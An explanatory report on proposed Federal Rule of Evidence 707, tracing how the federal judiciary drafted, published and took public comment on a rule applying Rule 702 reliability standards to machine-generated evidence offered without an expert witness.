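# Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707: approval for publication, public comment and the earliest effective date

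## The gap in the evidence rules and the steps for making a new one

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply the existing reliability tests for expert testimony to machine output that a party offers in a United States federal court without an expert witness to explain it. As of December 2026, the draft is on hold. The committee that wrote it revised the text in May 2026 and kept it back for further study, and no version can now take effect before December 2029.

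### Expert opinions and machine output

The Federal Rules of Evidence govern what a jury, or a judge sitting without one, may hear. Most witnesses testify to what they saw, heard or did. An expert can go further and give an opinion that draws on specialised knowledge. Jurors often cannot tell sound science from unsound, so Rule 702 has the trial judge check the opinion before they hear it. The party offering the expert, whom the rules call the proponent, has to show that:

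- (a) the expert's knowledge will help the jury or judge to understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact;
- (b) the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- (c) the testimony is the product of reliable principles and methods;
- (d) the opinion reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the facts of the case.

The judge's role as gatekeeper goes back to the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. The Court told trial judges to consider, among other things, whether a method had been tested and peer reviewed, how often it erred and whether scientists in the field accepted it. A 2000 amendment built that approach into Rule 702, and lawyers still use "Daubert" as shorthand for the whole inquiry. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed Rule 707 on the ground that AI output often functions like expert testimony and should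 therefore meet "Daubert-level" standards.

Rule 702 already covers software that an expert relies on. If a forensic analyst runs a program and adopts its answer, the program is part of the analyst's method, and the proponent must show that the method is reliable. This can be hard with machine learning, because the system derives its own patterns from training data and nobody may be able to explain how it reached a given answer. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) compares the problem to testimony based on long experience, where the witness has to explain how the experience leads to the conclusion. For a machine, the proponent could show how its makers trained it and use validation studies to show that its error rate is low.

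The law is much less clear when no expert testifies about the machine output. Judge Jesse Furman chairs the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (the Advisory Committee), which drafts changes to these rules. Furman (2025), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, described two ways machine output could reach a jury without an expert witness. A lay (non-expert) witness can present it, or the party offering it can use Rule 902(13), under which a qualified person certifies in writing that an electronic process or system generated a record and produces accurate results. The certificate replaces live testimony about authenticity.

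Furman gave three examples of output that might arrive by either route:

- an analysis of stock trading patterns, offered to prove causation;
- a comparison of two works in a copyright case, offered to prove that they are substantially similar;
- an assessment of how complex some software is, offered to show that a rival probably took the code.

A human who offered any of these conclusions would have to satisfy Rule 702. A year later, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) added the example of a facial recognition match presented by someone who merely "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works.

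The rule against hearsay does not obviously help either. It generally keeps out statements made outside court when a party offers them to prove that what they assert is true, mainly because the other side cannot cross-examine the absent speaker. In both reports, Furman took the view that the rule probably does not apply to machines, since nobody can cross-examine one. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, argues in an abstract reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) that the evidence rules mostly handle AI well but leave a gap when non-experts testify about its output. For example, no rule squarely stops a police officer from telling the jury that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator. Bellin would widen the definition of hearsay to cover statements by AI, then rely on the existing exceptions to sort the good evidence from the bad.

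Bellin and Furman disagree about how to fix the gap, but they describe it in similarly careful terms. Furman wrote that Rule 702 is "not clearly applicable" to output offered without an expert, which is weaker than saying that it cannot apply. A judge who thought a lay witness was in effect giving an expert opinion could still try to use Rule 702, or could exclude the evidence under Rule 403 if its unfair prejudice substantially outweighed its value, but no rule requires the judge to ask whether the machine is reliable.

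### Two standards of proof

The choice of rule also affects how sure the judge must be. Under Rule 104(a), the judge decides preliminary questions about whether evidence is admissible. In *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court held that the proponent must prove the facts behind such a decision by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning they are more likely true than not. The text of Rule 104(a) does not state this standard, and the omission has caused trouble. As Furman recounted in 2026, many courts treated the requirements of Rule 702 as points for the jury to weigh, when they are conditions the proponent must meet before the jury hears the evidence. For that reason, the 2023 amendment added the preponderance standard to the text of Rule 702. In May 2026, the Advisory Committee voted unanimously to seek public comment on doing the same in Rule 104(a).

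The standard is lower for authenticity, the question of whether an item is what its proponent says it is. Rule 901(a) requires only evidence "sufficient to support a finding", which lawyers call the prima facie standard. Rule 104(b) contains the same phrase, and in *Huddleston v. United States* (1988) the Court read it to mean that the judge asks only whether a jury could reasonably find the fact more likely than not, even if the judge does not believe it.

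Rule 901(b)(9) applies that lower standard to machines. It allows a party to authenticate an item with evidence that describes a process or system and shows that it "produces an accurate result". Rule 902(13) allows a party to make the same showing with a certificate. Suppose a prosecutor offers a facial-recognition match. After hearing about the software, the judge puts the chance that the match is accurate at 40 per cent but accepts that a reasonable juror could find it accurate. The judge must exclude the match if Rule 702 applies, but if authenticity is the only test, the match passes and the defence must find another objection.

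Rule 901(b)(9) is awkward because it treats accuracy, which is a question of reliability, as a test of authenticity. Edward Imwinkelried, an evidence scholar, has called it "an apple among oranges" and wants it repealed. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*'s online edition, examined what repeal would disturb by collecting federal opinions on the provision from January 2020 to April 2026, and found only nineteen. The court found the evidence admissible or potentially so in twelve, and excluded it or held that it should have been excluded in the other seven. The party offering the evidence had relied on Rule 901(b)(9) in only two cases.

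Some of these courts demanded more than the prima facie standard suggests. A federal court in Mississippi refused to accept tracking data from a UPS truck on certificates alone, because the certificates did not address the system's accuracy. Another, in Louisiana, considered Google Earth screenshots of a roof and drew on an earlier appellate discussion under which the proponent would have to establish the reliability of Google Earth itself. The authenticity rules can therefore require some proof of reliability, and the gap is narrower in practice than the standards alone suggest. But the sample is small and almost all of it concerns ordinary records from phones, computers and GPS devices, so it is poor evidence of how a court would treat a machine-learning system's conclusion about causation or identity.

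Daniel Capra, a Fordham law professor who drafts rules and memoranda as the Advisory Committee's Reporter, agreed in October 2025 that the accuracy language was in the wrong place. But he advised against repealing Rule 901(b)(9), since parties might need it for simple devices such as electric scales and blood pressure machines. The Advisory Committee followed his advice in November and left the provision unchanged. It also agreed to explain in the committee note, the official commentary on Rule 707, that the new rule would make Rule 901(b)(9) irrelevant wherever the two overlapped.

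The committee had also considered amending Rule 702 to cover machine-generated evidence. Furman gave two reasons for rejecting the idea. The judiciary had amended that rule as recently as 2023, and a subdivision about machines would be too specific, and too hard to draft, for a rule that covers every kind of expert. That left the option of a separate rule, which has to go through the full rulemaking process.

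### How a federal evidence rule is made

The process rests on the Rules Enabling Act, which occupies the chapter of the U.S. Code headed *Rules of Courts* (2022). Its central provision, *28 U.S.C. § 2072* of the U.S. Code, gives the Supreme Court power to prescribe rules of evidence for the federal district courts and courts of appeals, provided that the rules do not "abridge, enlarge or modify any substantive right". In practice the Court acts at the end of a long chain of committees:

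1. **Advisory Committee.** Its members include judges and representatives of the Justice Department and the federal defenders. It studies a problem, drafts a rule and a committee note, and votes on whether to recommend publication.
2. **Standing Committee.** This is the Judicial Conference's Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure, which oversees the advisory committees for all the federal rules. It decides whether to publish the draft.
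3. **Publication and comment.** Anyone may send written comments, and the Advisory Committee may hold hearings. The two most recent rounds for evidence rules each opened on 15 August and closed in the middle of the following February.
4. **Advisory Committee again.** Having read the comments, it can recommend the rule for final approval, revise it or set it aside. A substantial revision can mean going back to publication.
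5. **Standing Committee again.** It decides whether to recommend the rule to the Judicial Conference, and often edits the text or note as it does so.
6. **Judicial Conference.** This is the policymaking body of the federal courts. The Chief Justice presides over the chief judges of the circuits and a district judge from each regional circuit. If they approve, the rule goes to the Supreme Court with a recommendation to adopt it.
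7. **Supreme Court.** The Court adopts the rule by order and sends it to Congress.
8. **Congress.** It does not have to vote. The rule takes effect on the appointed date unless a statute provides otherwise.

Section 2073(d), as reprinted in *Rules of Courts (Sections 2071, 2072, 2073, 2074)*, requires a body that recommends a rule to provide the proposed text, an explanatory note and a written report that includes any minority views. Failure to do so does not invalidate the rule.

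Under section 2074(a), the Supreme Court must send a rule to Congress "not later than May 1" of the year it is to take effect, and the rule can take effect "no earlier than December 1" of that year, which gives Congress at least seven months to intervene. If a rule reaches the Court too late for the May deadline, the earliest it can take effect is 1 December of the following year. Delays at earlier stages can also set a rule back a year. The rules committees hold regular meetings only twice a year, according to the U.S. Courts' *Meetings and Hearings of the Rules Committees*, so a draft that is not ready for one meeting usually waits about six months for the next.

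### A completed example: Rule 801(d)(1)(A)

An amendment to the hearsay rule that is one publication cycle ahead of Rule 707 shows how long rulemaking takes when little goes wrong. Under the old Rule 801(d)(1)(A), a party could always use a witness's earlier, contradictory statement to attack the witness's credibility, but the statement counted as proof of what it asserted only if the witness had made it under penalty of perjury at a trial, hearing, deposition or similar proceeding. The amendment removes that condition, so the jury can treat any such statement as proof as long as the witness is in court and open to cross-examination about it.

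The proposal drew eight public comments, largely favourable, and Furman reported that the Advisory Committee then backed it by 8 votes to 1. The Standing Committee approved it unanimously. The Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure's *Minutes* (2025) show that its review can be detailed. One judge asked whether a related rule on disclosure also needed changing, and the chair, Judge John Bates, had "proving" in the committee note replaced with "assessing". The Judicial Conference of the United States (2025) approved the amendment that September. The Supreme Court of the United States (2026) adopted it the following April and ordered that it govern all cases begun after the effective date and, where "just and practicable", cases already pending.

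| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
| Public comment | 15 August 2024 to 17 February 2025 |
| Advisory Committee recommends final approval | 2 May 2025 |
| Standing Committee approves | 10 June 2025 |
| Judicial Conference approves | 16 September 2025 |
| Judicial Conference's secretary sends it to the Supreme Court | 16 October 2025 |
| Supreme Court adopts it and sends it to Congress | 8 April 2026 |
| Due to take effect, barring an act of Congress | 1 December 2026 |

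The period from publication to the effective date is about two years and three and a half months, even though the amendment deletes only one clause and hardly anyone opposed it. More than 21 of those months fall after the comment period closed.

Other proposals have run into trouble at the late stages. The Judicial Conference approved changes to Appellate Rules 29 and 32 on the same day as the hearsay amendment. They were withdrawn while before the Supreme Court, at a request made in March 2026, according to a footnote in the package the Court sent to Congress (Supreme Court of the United States, 2026). An amendment to Evidence Rule 609 that would make it harder to use a defendant's past convictions at trial went out for comment alongside Rule 707. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee voted 7–2 to give it final approval, with the Justice Department in favour. By October, according to Law360's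 *New Rule On Invoking Defendant's Past Convictions Hits Snag*, the senior executive arm of the Judicial Conference had intervened and the department had withdrawn its support.

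## The June 2025 vote to publish Rule 707

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules began its work on AI in October 2023 with a panel of two specialists. They explained the technology and, the committee reported, suggested an amendment on deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings or images that pass for real. Scope was already a problem at a second panel in April 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Mull Defining 'Moving Target' AI in Evidence Rules* (2024) reported that some judges worried a broad definition of AI would cover receipts and thermometers.

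In November 2024 the committee separated deepfakes, which raise a problem of authenticity, from machine learning, which raises one of reliability. The members had a draft rule for deepfakes, Rule 901(c), but kept it in reserve because the existing rules might prove flexible enough. For machine learning, Furman reported, they tentatively agreed to apply the standards of Rule 702 through a new Rule 707 rather than amend Rule 702, a general rule that had been amended as recently as 2023.

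### How wide to make the rule

The first draft covered "the output of a process or system" and exempted basic scientific instruments and "routinely relied upon commercial software". By the spring, Capra wanted to remove the software exemption. He pointed out in the May agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) that people would soon rely routinely on ChatGPT, if they did not already, so the exemption could leave the rule with little to cover.

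Capra also offered a narrower draft, limited to machine learning, which would have excluded thermometers without needing an exemption. He asked Andrea Roth, a law professor who had been advising the committee, about it. Roth replied that a program need not learn from data to raise the same concerns, and gave blood-alcohol software and Fitbit sleep tracking as examples. Capra favored the wider draft. He thought that sensible judges would not hold expert hearings on simple instruments, and that the line between machine learning and other algorithms was fuzzy and likely to get fuzzier.

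### The 8–1 vote of 2 May 2025

The Justice Department disagreed. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, told the meeting that the Department's specialists had tried to separate "machine generated" output from "AI" output but had struggled to draw clear lines. Many people do not realise that their phones rely on machine learning. A rule on all machine-generated evidence would therefore cover far more than the AI concerns that had prompted the project, and might require a Rule 702 showing for almost anything. The Department considered the existing Rule 702 sufficient.

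Shapiro also asked how machine output would ever reach a jury without a witness, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Minutes of the Meeting of May 2, 2025* (2025). Capra answered that it could happen often, through a Rule 902(13) certificate. Another member gave the example of a government agent who runs facial recognition software and testifies to the match.

The members had little experience against which to judge these possibilities. One had never seen machine output offered without an accompanying witness. Furman had not yet seen it offered without an expert in his own courtroom, though he expected to soon. An article in the agenda book cited four decisions from 2024, but they do not show much of a gap in the existing rules, since all four courts dealt with the output without a Rule 707. In two, federal judges in New York rejected ChatGPT's answers as support for lawyers'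 hourly rates. In the other two, state judges rejected the work of experts who had used AI. One of those experts had relied on Microsoft Copilot for a damages calculation, and when the judge repeated the queries, Copilot gave a different answer each time.

The members did tighten the draft at the meeting. Judge John Bates, who chaired the Standing Committee and was sitting in, feared that the rule would cover every Google search history admitted under a certificate. Capra replied that a defendant's search for somewhere to buy a gun is not an expert conclusion. The members added the words "without an expert witness" to the text and a paragraph on certificates to the note. At Shapiro's request, they also deleted from the note an example about DNA software, which the Department said does not rely on AI. The rule's text does not exempt DNA software.

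Eight members then voted to publish, and the Department voted against. One of the eight said he was voting to invite comment, not for ultimate adoption, and Furman said the same of his own vote.

### The published draft

The text published for comment in the Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure's *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2025) is two sentences long and has four operative parts.

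- **"When machine-generated evidence is offered without an expert witness".** The rule applies if the output comes in alone, under a certificate or through a lay witness. If an expert testifies on the basis of the output, Rule 702 governs instead. The text does not define "machine-generated evidence".
- **"and would be subject to Rule 702 if testified to by a witness".** This is the main limit on the rule. The judge has to imagine a person giving the same conclusion from the witness stand and ask whether it would be expert testimony. The drafters avoided "expert witness" here because everything an expert says as an expert is subject to Rule 702, which would have made the test circular.
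- **The court "may admit the evidence only if it satisfies" Rule 702(a) to (d).** The reference leaves out Rule 702's opening words, which deal with a witness's qualifications. Those words also contain the preponderance standard, so for Rule 707 the standard has to come from Rule 104(a). Capra told the Standing Committee in June that a prima facie showing would not be enough.
- **"This rule does not apply to the output of simple scientific instruments."** Judges decide which instruments qualify. The committee thought the range too wide, and the technology too changeable, for a list in the text.

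The committee note begins with the ways a machine's inference can go wrong. Someone may use the process for a purpose its makers did not intend, which the committee called "function creep". The analysis may contain errors, the underlying data or formulas may be biased, and the process may be impossible to interpret. The committee mainly argues that a party should not be able to avoid Rule 702 by offering a machine's output directly instead of through an expert. Having a technician type in a question and print the answer does not solve this problem, and neither does a Rule 902(13) certificate.

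The note suggests that the judge mainly ask whether the inputs are good enough to produce a valid result, including whether the training data represent the population in the case, and whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case. It lists a mercury thermometer, an electronic scale and a battery-operated digital thermometer as examples of exempt instruments. The committee added that it did not mean to encourage parties to replace live experts with machines, a risk Bates had raised the previous autumn.

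### An example: two posters and a similarity score

Suppose an illustrator sues a publisher for copying a poster and offers a printout from image-comparison software as evidence. The printout rates the two posters 92 per cent similar and includes the conclusion that one derives from the other. The only witness is an employee who uploaded the files and printed the result. A human analyst would have to satisfy Rule 702 to give the same opinion.

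Under the current rules, the illustrator must show that the printout is relevant and offer prima facie proof that it is authentic, which the employee's testimony or a certificate could provide. The publisher can object under Rule 702 or Rule 403, but no rule clearly requires the illustrator to convince the judge that the software is reliable.

Under the published draft, the illustrator would have to persuade the judge that each of these things is more likely true than not:

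- (a) The score helps the jurors with something they could not judge as well by looking at the two posters.
- (b) The files were accurate copies of the right works, and the data behind the software were adequate for artwork of this kind.
- (c) The method can tell copying from a shared style. Tests on pairs of images with a known history would be good evidence.
- (d) The software worked properly on these two files and was suited to the task. A program built to find duplicate photographs might not be.

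The employee could vouch for the files and perhaps for the steps taken to run the program. The rest would have to come from the developer, validation studies or someone who understands the method. According to the article in the agenda book, a judge might also ask whether the opponent and independent researchers had enough access to the program to test it, though the published note does not mention access.

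The published draft does not require an expert to supply this proof. A judge deciding admissibility under Rule 104(a) can consider material that the jury may not, such as a sworn statement from the developer, so the printout could reach the jury even if only the employee takes the stand. The revised draft of May 2026 would ordinarily require an expert.

### The Standing Committee's discussion on 10 June 2025

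The Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure (the Standing Committee) took up the draft at Bates's last meeting as chair. According to the minutes, members generally supported the effort but had considerable doubt about the details.

A practising lawyer on the committee asked how Rule 702(a), which concerns whether an expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury, could apply to a machine. Furman conceded that parts of Rule 702 were an awkward fit, but he thought that was worth accepting to give judges a standard they already knew.

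A judge then questioned the statement in the note that Rule 707 does not apply where the court can take judicial notice that the output is reliable. Judicial notice allows a court to accept a fact without proof because nobody can reasonably dispute it. The judge feared that parties would use judicial notice to get around Rule 702 and asked whether the sentence could be removed. It stayed in the note after Capra explained that courts already take judicial notice of Google Maps, and that a member of the Advisory Committee had seen no point in a hearing on something a court had already accepted as reliable.

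Discussion of advance notice to the other side took longer. Shapiro said an opponent needs warning to prepare a rebuttal. The draft note applied "the notice principles applicable to expert opinion testimony", and Bates could not tell what that included. Civil Rule 26 can require a written expert report, while Criminal Rule 16 has its own disclosure duties. One judge suggested naming the relevant rules. Capra resisted because rule numbers change and detailed provisions might interfere with the civil and criminal rules committees, which the Advisory Committee considered the proper bodies to handle disclosure. The compromise was to add a reference to reports of examinations and tests. The judge who proposed it thought machine output resembled a test result more than an expert's opinion, and that the wider wording would bring in useful duties such as the continuing duty to disclose.

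Shapiro also repeated the Department's main objection, that machine-generated evidence is a far broader category than the rule's real target, which she took to be expert-like results from generative AI. The objection has force, since the title and first clause would cover almost any computer output, and nearly all the limits on the rule's scope come from the second clause. But Roth's examples count against Shapiro's alternative, because a rule for generative AI alone would miss conventional forensic software, whose conclusions may be just as hard for a jury to assess.

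The committee made six edits, none of which touched the scope:

| Place | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Text, first sentence | "it if" (a typing error) | "if it" |
| Text, exemption | "basic scientific instruments" | "simple scientific instruments" |
| Note, on Rule 902(13) | "authenticated" | "self-authenticated" |
| Note, on live experts | "The rule" | "This rule" |
| Note, on live experts | "machine evidence" | "machine-generated evidence" |
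| Note, on notice | principles for expert opinion testimony | principles for expert opinion testimony and for reports of examinations and tests |

A judge suggested changing "basic" to "simple", the word already used in the note, thinking it captured the idea better. The version released in August also shortened "expert opinion testimony" to "expert opinions" in the sentence about notice.

The Standing Committee then approved publication over one objection, from the Justice Department.

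### What the vote meant

The vote authorised the judiciary to ask for comments. Furman told the Standing Committee that, unlike some drafts, this one was not being published on the assumption that it was on track for final approval. He said the Advisory Committee was "agnostic" about whether the rule should ever be adopted. "We don't know whether this should be ultimately approved," he said, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* (2025). Furman wrote in his report that the committee had limited expertise in technology and hoped to learn whether courts needed the rule and which kinds of output it should cover.

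At the May meeting a member had correctly warned that the public would assume the rule was on its way to approval whatever the committee intended. The day after the June vote, the law firm Nelson Mullins (2025) described Rule 707 to clients as "newly adopted" and wrote of its "formal adoption", though the rule had only been approved for public comment. The title of a republished version of the alert, which UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* cites, credited the Judicial Conference with approving the rule, but the Conference had not voted on it and still has not. The library's page also quotes the superseded wording of 2 May, under which the court "must find" that the evidence meets Rule 702. Another firm's alert, RumbergerKirk's *New AI Rule, Old Standard*, correctly describes the June decision as approval for public comment but attributes it to the Advisory Committee, which had voted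 on 2 May, rather than to the Standing Committee.

The judiciary published the draft on 15 August 2025. In the covering memorandum from the Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure, Bates stressed that the committee had "only approved the proposals for publication and comment". He invited written comments until 16 February 2026 and said the proposals would take effect on 1 December 2027 if they cleared every remaining stage on time.

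## The hearings and written comments, August 2025 to February 2026

By 5 November 2025, almost twelve weeks into the comment period, nobody had submitted a comment on Rule 707. The Advisory Committee met that day, online because of a federal government shutdown, and Furman told the members that he hoped for a better response before the deadline.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 August 2025 | Comment period opens |
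| 5 November 2025 | Advisory Committee meets online |
| 15 January 2026 | First public hearing |
| 29 January 2026 | Second public hearing |
| 16 February 2026 | Comment period closes |

### The November 2025 meeting

Capra was not worried by the silence. He said that most comments arrive in the last days and that law professors almost always write in to criticise, so hearing nothing from them was probably good news. His remarks are in the minutes included in the agenda book for the committee's May meeting (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026).

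The members left the text of the rule alone until they could read the comments, though they agreed not to narrow it to "machine learning" or to substitute "computer-generated". They also supported three additions to the committee note:

- A proponent will find the reliability standards difficult, and sometimes impossible, to meet without an expert.
- If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the output, unless something else, such as validation studies, shows a low error rate.
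- The judge should consider telling jurors not to assume that output is reliable, or unreliable, simply because a machine produced it. The member who suggested this was concerned that jurors would have no cross-examination to help them weigh it.

Roth, attending as a guest, proposed that judges also consider whether independent researchers had validated a system and could obtain licences to study it. Shapiro, speaking for the Justice Department, objected that this would put "a thumb on the scale" against the government's proprietary software. Furman kept the proposal in brackets for the spring.

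### Who testified and who wrote

Both hearings took place by video, with ten minutes for each witness. The transcript of the 15 January hearing lists six witnesses, one of whom spoke only about Rule 609 (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). Another 13 testified on 29 January, all on Rule 707 (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026), bringing the total on that rule to 18. Capra later wrote that 13 people had testified at the two hearings, which matches the count for the second hearing alone.

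Witnesses from business and the defence bar included Alex Dahl of Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that speaks for corporate defendants; Robert Levy of Exxon Mobil; and Christina Cambo, an insurance defence lawyer from Florida. Jeannine Kenney of Hausfeld and Mark Abramowitz of DiCello Levitt, both plaintiffs' firms, testified, as did the American Association for Justice, the plaintiffs' lawyers' association. Nicole Owens, who runs the federal defender office in Idaho, testified as a criminal practitioner. Roth also testified. The Justice Department made its arguments in a letter of 13 February.

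Capra summarised the written comments in a memorandum dated 5 April 2026. He counted 59 on Rule 707:

| Position | Comments |
|---|---|
| Full support | 3 |
| Support with changes | 27 |
| Opposed | 27 |

These add up to 57. Capra described one more as 18 pages long and hardly about the rule, and did not classify the last. But his summary lists 65 submissions, and the May agenda gives the number as "more than 70". Furman separately reported 15 comments on Rule 609. Adding those to Capra's 59 gives 74, which may explain the agenda's figure, but this explanation appears in neither document.

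The tally does not reliably show whether lawyers wanted courts to regulate AI evidence, because some supporters asked for major changes and some opponents, including Lawyers for Civil Justice, wanted a stricter rule. Capra did not list the American Bar Association among the commenters. The American Board of Trial Advocates, which called the rule premature, is a different organisation.

### The breadth of "machine-generated"

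According to Capra, every negative comment and some of the favourable ones complained that "machine-generated" was too broad. The American Association for Justice said the term covered every machine imaginable, from household appliances to mobile devices. The Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, thought it was poorly matched to the committee's concerns about AI. Levy noted that Microsoft Teams was recording the hearing and said he could not tell which parts of such a recording a party would have to prove reliable. He feared that lawyers would use the rule to challenge ordinary business records.

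The Justice Department listed evidence that courts already accept from lay witnesses, such as security video, door-badge logs and the contents of phones copied with Cellebrite software. Every federal appeals court to consider Cellebrite extractions has allowed them without an expert. The Department saw a paradox in the proposal, because Rule 702 already applies to output that needs an expert and Rule 707 would not apply to output that doesn't. But this argument leaves out the case the rule was written for, in which the output should have an expert and the party does not call one.

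Capra called the complaints about faxes and emails "overheated". He thought the drafters could have written just "evidence" without changing the rule's scope, because the published draft already covers only expert-like conclusions. In his view, it would also make no difference if they adopted "machine opinions", as Lawyers for Civil Justice and the Innocence Project wanted, or the New York City Bar's "machine-generated inferential evidence". Citing the "politics of rulemaking", he still recommended a narrower term, "artificial intelligence", which Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, and Professor Maura Grossman had suggested in their comment supporting the rule. Roth repeated her earlier warning about leaving out conventional software.

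Kenney gave a harder example from her firm's price-fixing cases, in which the defendant's own pricing algorithm may be central evidence. The algorithm's predictions of demand would sound like expert opinion if a witness gave them, so she feared that the plaintiff would have to prove that the defendant's software was accurate. Capra told her at the hearing that the rule did not cover such evidence. She replied that, under the text, coverage depends on what the output resembles, not on why a party offers it. Her concern seems justified at least where the plaintiff needs the jury to believe the predictions, though it is weaker where the plaintiff only wants to show what the company relied on. Capra did not return to the example in April.

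### "Simple scientific instruments"

The Center for Democracy and Technology thought this exemption too narrow, while several trial lawyers feared it would let in readings that deserved a challenge.

The Justice Department focused on thermometers. The committee note exempts two kinds, and the Department asked whether the exemption also covers the thermocouple in an oven or the thermistor in a refrigerator. It also argued that the exemption made little sense, because a lay witness can already report a temperature as a plain fact, and exempting the thermometer implies that Rule 702 might otherwise apply to it.

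Abramowitz was more worried about what companies would try to fit into the exemption. Drug and cosmetics makers log complaints about products already on sale, and those logs can show what a company knew about a danger. He expected AI to take over the logging. If the system recorded chest pain as heartburn, a warning would be missing from the evidence, and the company might defend the system as a simple tool, little more than an answering machine. A court would have to read the exemption very broadly to accept that defense, but Roth had raised a similar concern in November, when she said that parties might pass off sophisticated proprietary software as "simple math".

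The Marsh Law Firm proposed asking whether a device measures something or infers it. The ACLU and Roth preferred to delete the sentence exempting simple instruments and rely on judicial notice for instruments that nobody could reasonably doubt. Capra conceded the point, writing that the exemption "got no love" and was probably unnecessary, because the readings of simple instruments either qualify for judicial notice or are not equivalent to expert testimony.

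### A way to avoid calling an expert

The published draft sets out what a party must prove if it offers machine output without an expert, and many commenters thought this would encourage parties to do without one. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) said that the rule would encourage parties to remove experts from trials. Lawyers for Civil Justice had the same fear, and Kenney, from the plaintiffs' side, agreed.

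The ACLU strongly favoured the rule but wanted an expert to establish reliability. It described police officers who testify that they used an investigative tool as they were trained to, without knowing how it works. Under the published draft, prosecutors might make up for the officer's ignorance with documents, which cannot be cross-examined and often come from the company that sells the tool to the police. A generally accurate tool can also fail in a particular case because someone did not calibrate it or update its software. The New York City Bar and the Innocence Project also wanted an expert.

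Roth replied that the critics had the rule's effect backwards, because parties can already offer this output without an expert and the rule would add a reliability test. Capra agreed and said he hoped nobody would ever use Rule 707, which he compared to a "Go Back" road sign. Roth and Capra were right about the law, but the critics were also worried about how judges and lawyers would read the rule. Its text does not mention that an expert will usually be necessary, and the warning the committee had approved in November was only in the note.

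By April, Capra saw a good case for putting the requirement in the text. He considered two objections:

- **Cost.** An expert is expensive, but a party that offers the output alone is trying to avoid the same expense that Rule 702 would impose.
- **Other proof.** Independent testing might establish that a system is reliable. Jeffrey Fazio, a commenter, said that the platform he was developing could meet Rule 702's standards without a human sponsor. Capra noted his personal interest, but did not want a rule that such technology might make obsolete.

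Capra drafted versions with and without an absolute requirement. He was more doubtful about making the expert appear at trial as well as at the hearing on admissibility. No federal evidence rule requires this, and it would be hard to specify what the expert would have to say. Requiring both would in effect turn Rule 707 into Rule 702.

### Separate tests for machines

Dahl told the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules that Rule 702 was written for people. Part (a) refers to the expert's knowledge, so every judge would have to decide what that means for an algorithm. Because those decisions would interpret Rule 702, they could also change how courts treat human experts. He wanted a self-contained rule covering matters such as training, validation and error rates, with a higher standard than Rule 702 because nobody can cross-examine a machine. The Washington Legal Foundation also wanted a stricter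 standard than preponderance of the evidence.

Several civil liberties groups objected to Rule 702 as well. The Center for Democracy and Technology and five other organisations complained that it does not address training data. NACDL suggested adapting the Rule 702 factors and applying them whether an expert or a lay witness presents the output.

Capra's main reply concerned consistency. Suppose a party offers a damages estimate from an AI program. If an expert relies on the estimate, Rule 702 governs it. If Rule 707 had different tests, the same estimate might fail with an expert and pass without one. He also took five factors that the Innocence Project had proposed for a separate rule and matched each to the existing law:

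| Innocence Project's factor | Capra's match |
|---|---|
| The data represent the population in the case | Sufficient facts or data |
| The training and validation methods are sound and independently tested | Reliable methods |
| The system has proved accurate in this kind of use | The *Daubert* requirement that a method fit the question |
| The particular run had no errors or inconsistencies | Reliable methods and reliable application |
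| The system's record supports the particular inference | Reliable application |

The comparison is a good answer to the claim that Rule 702 leaves something out, but not to Dahl's argument for a higher standard, because a printout, unlike an expert who relies on a program, cannot be cross-examined. Requiring an expert to establish reliability would only partly solve this problem, because the jury might still see the output without hearing from the expert. Capra did accept that the new rule should set out the Rule 702 requirements in full and that the note should list more factors specific to AI.

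Dahl also wanted to exclude any result that nobody can explain, arguing that no court would accept an expert who could not say how he reached his conclusion. Capra thought a judge sometimes could accept such an expert, if other evidence supported the opinion and the expert had a demonstrably low error rate. Dahl deferred to him on the case law but maintained that the wording of Rule 702 favored exclusion.

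Jonathan Redgrave, who testified on 29 January, and two co-authors went further, proposing to bar AI output as expert testimony but allow it as "ordinary fact evidence". Roth thought that their ban could cover a digital thermometer and that the exception could be broad enough to defeat the ban. Their definition covered only systems that cannot be cross-examined, which might leave out a chatbot that answers questions.

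Cambo worried that a radiologist might avoid Rule 707 by basing an opinion on an AI diagnosis, because Rule 703 lets experts rely on inadmissible facts. Roth replied that Rule 703 is not a separate route to admission and that the radiologist's opinion would still have to satisfy Rule 702.

### Whether courts need the rule

Capra counted 24 commenters who thought a rule was necessary now and 12 who thought it premature. Thomas Allman, a retired lawyer, had spent years working on Civil Rule 37(e), which deals with lost electronic data. He told the committee that the rulemakers "jumped the gun" on that rule in 2006 and had to rewrite it in 2015. The Federal Magistrate Judges Association also preferred to wait and see what problems arose. The Justice Department called Rule 707 a "solution in search of a problem".

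Civil and criminal lawyers had different experiences. Kenney could hardly imagine a civil litigator offering machine output alone, because a jury is more likely to trust a well-qualified and likeable expert. Owens said that police witnesses and case agents were already presenting results from software that recognizes patterns, does probabilistic matching or enhances recordings. Trial judges often rule on such evidence without a written opinion, so the lack of reported cases does not show that the problem is rare. This is plausible, but it also means that nobody knows how common the problem is, and Owens's written testimony named no cases.

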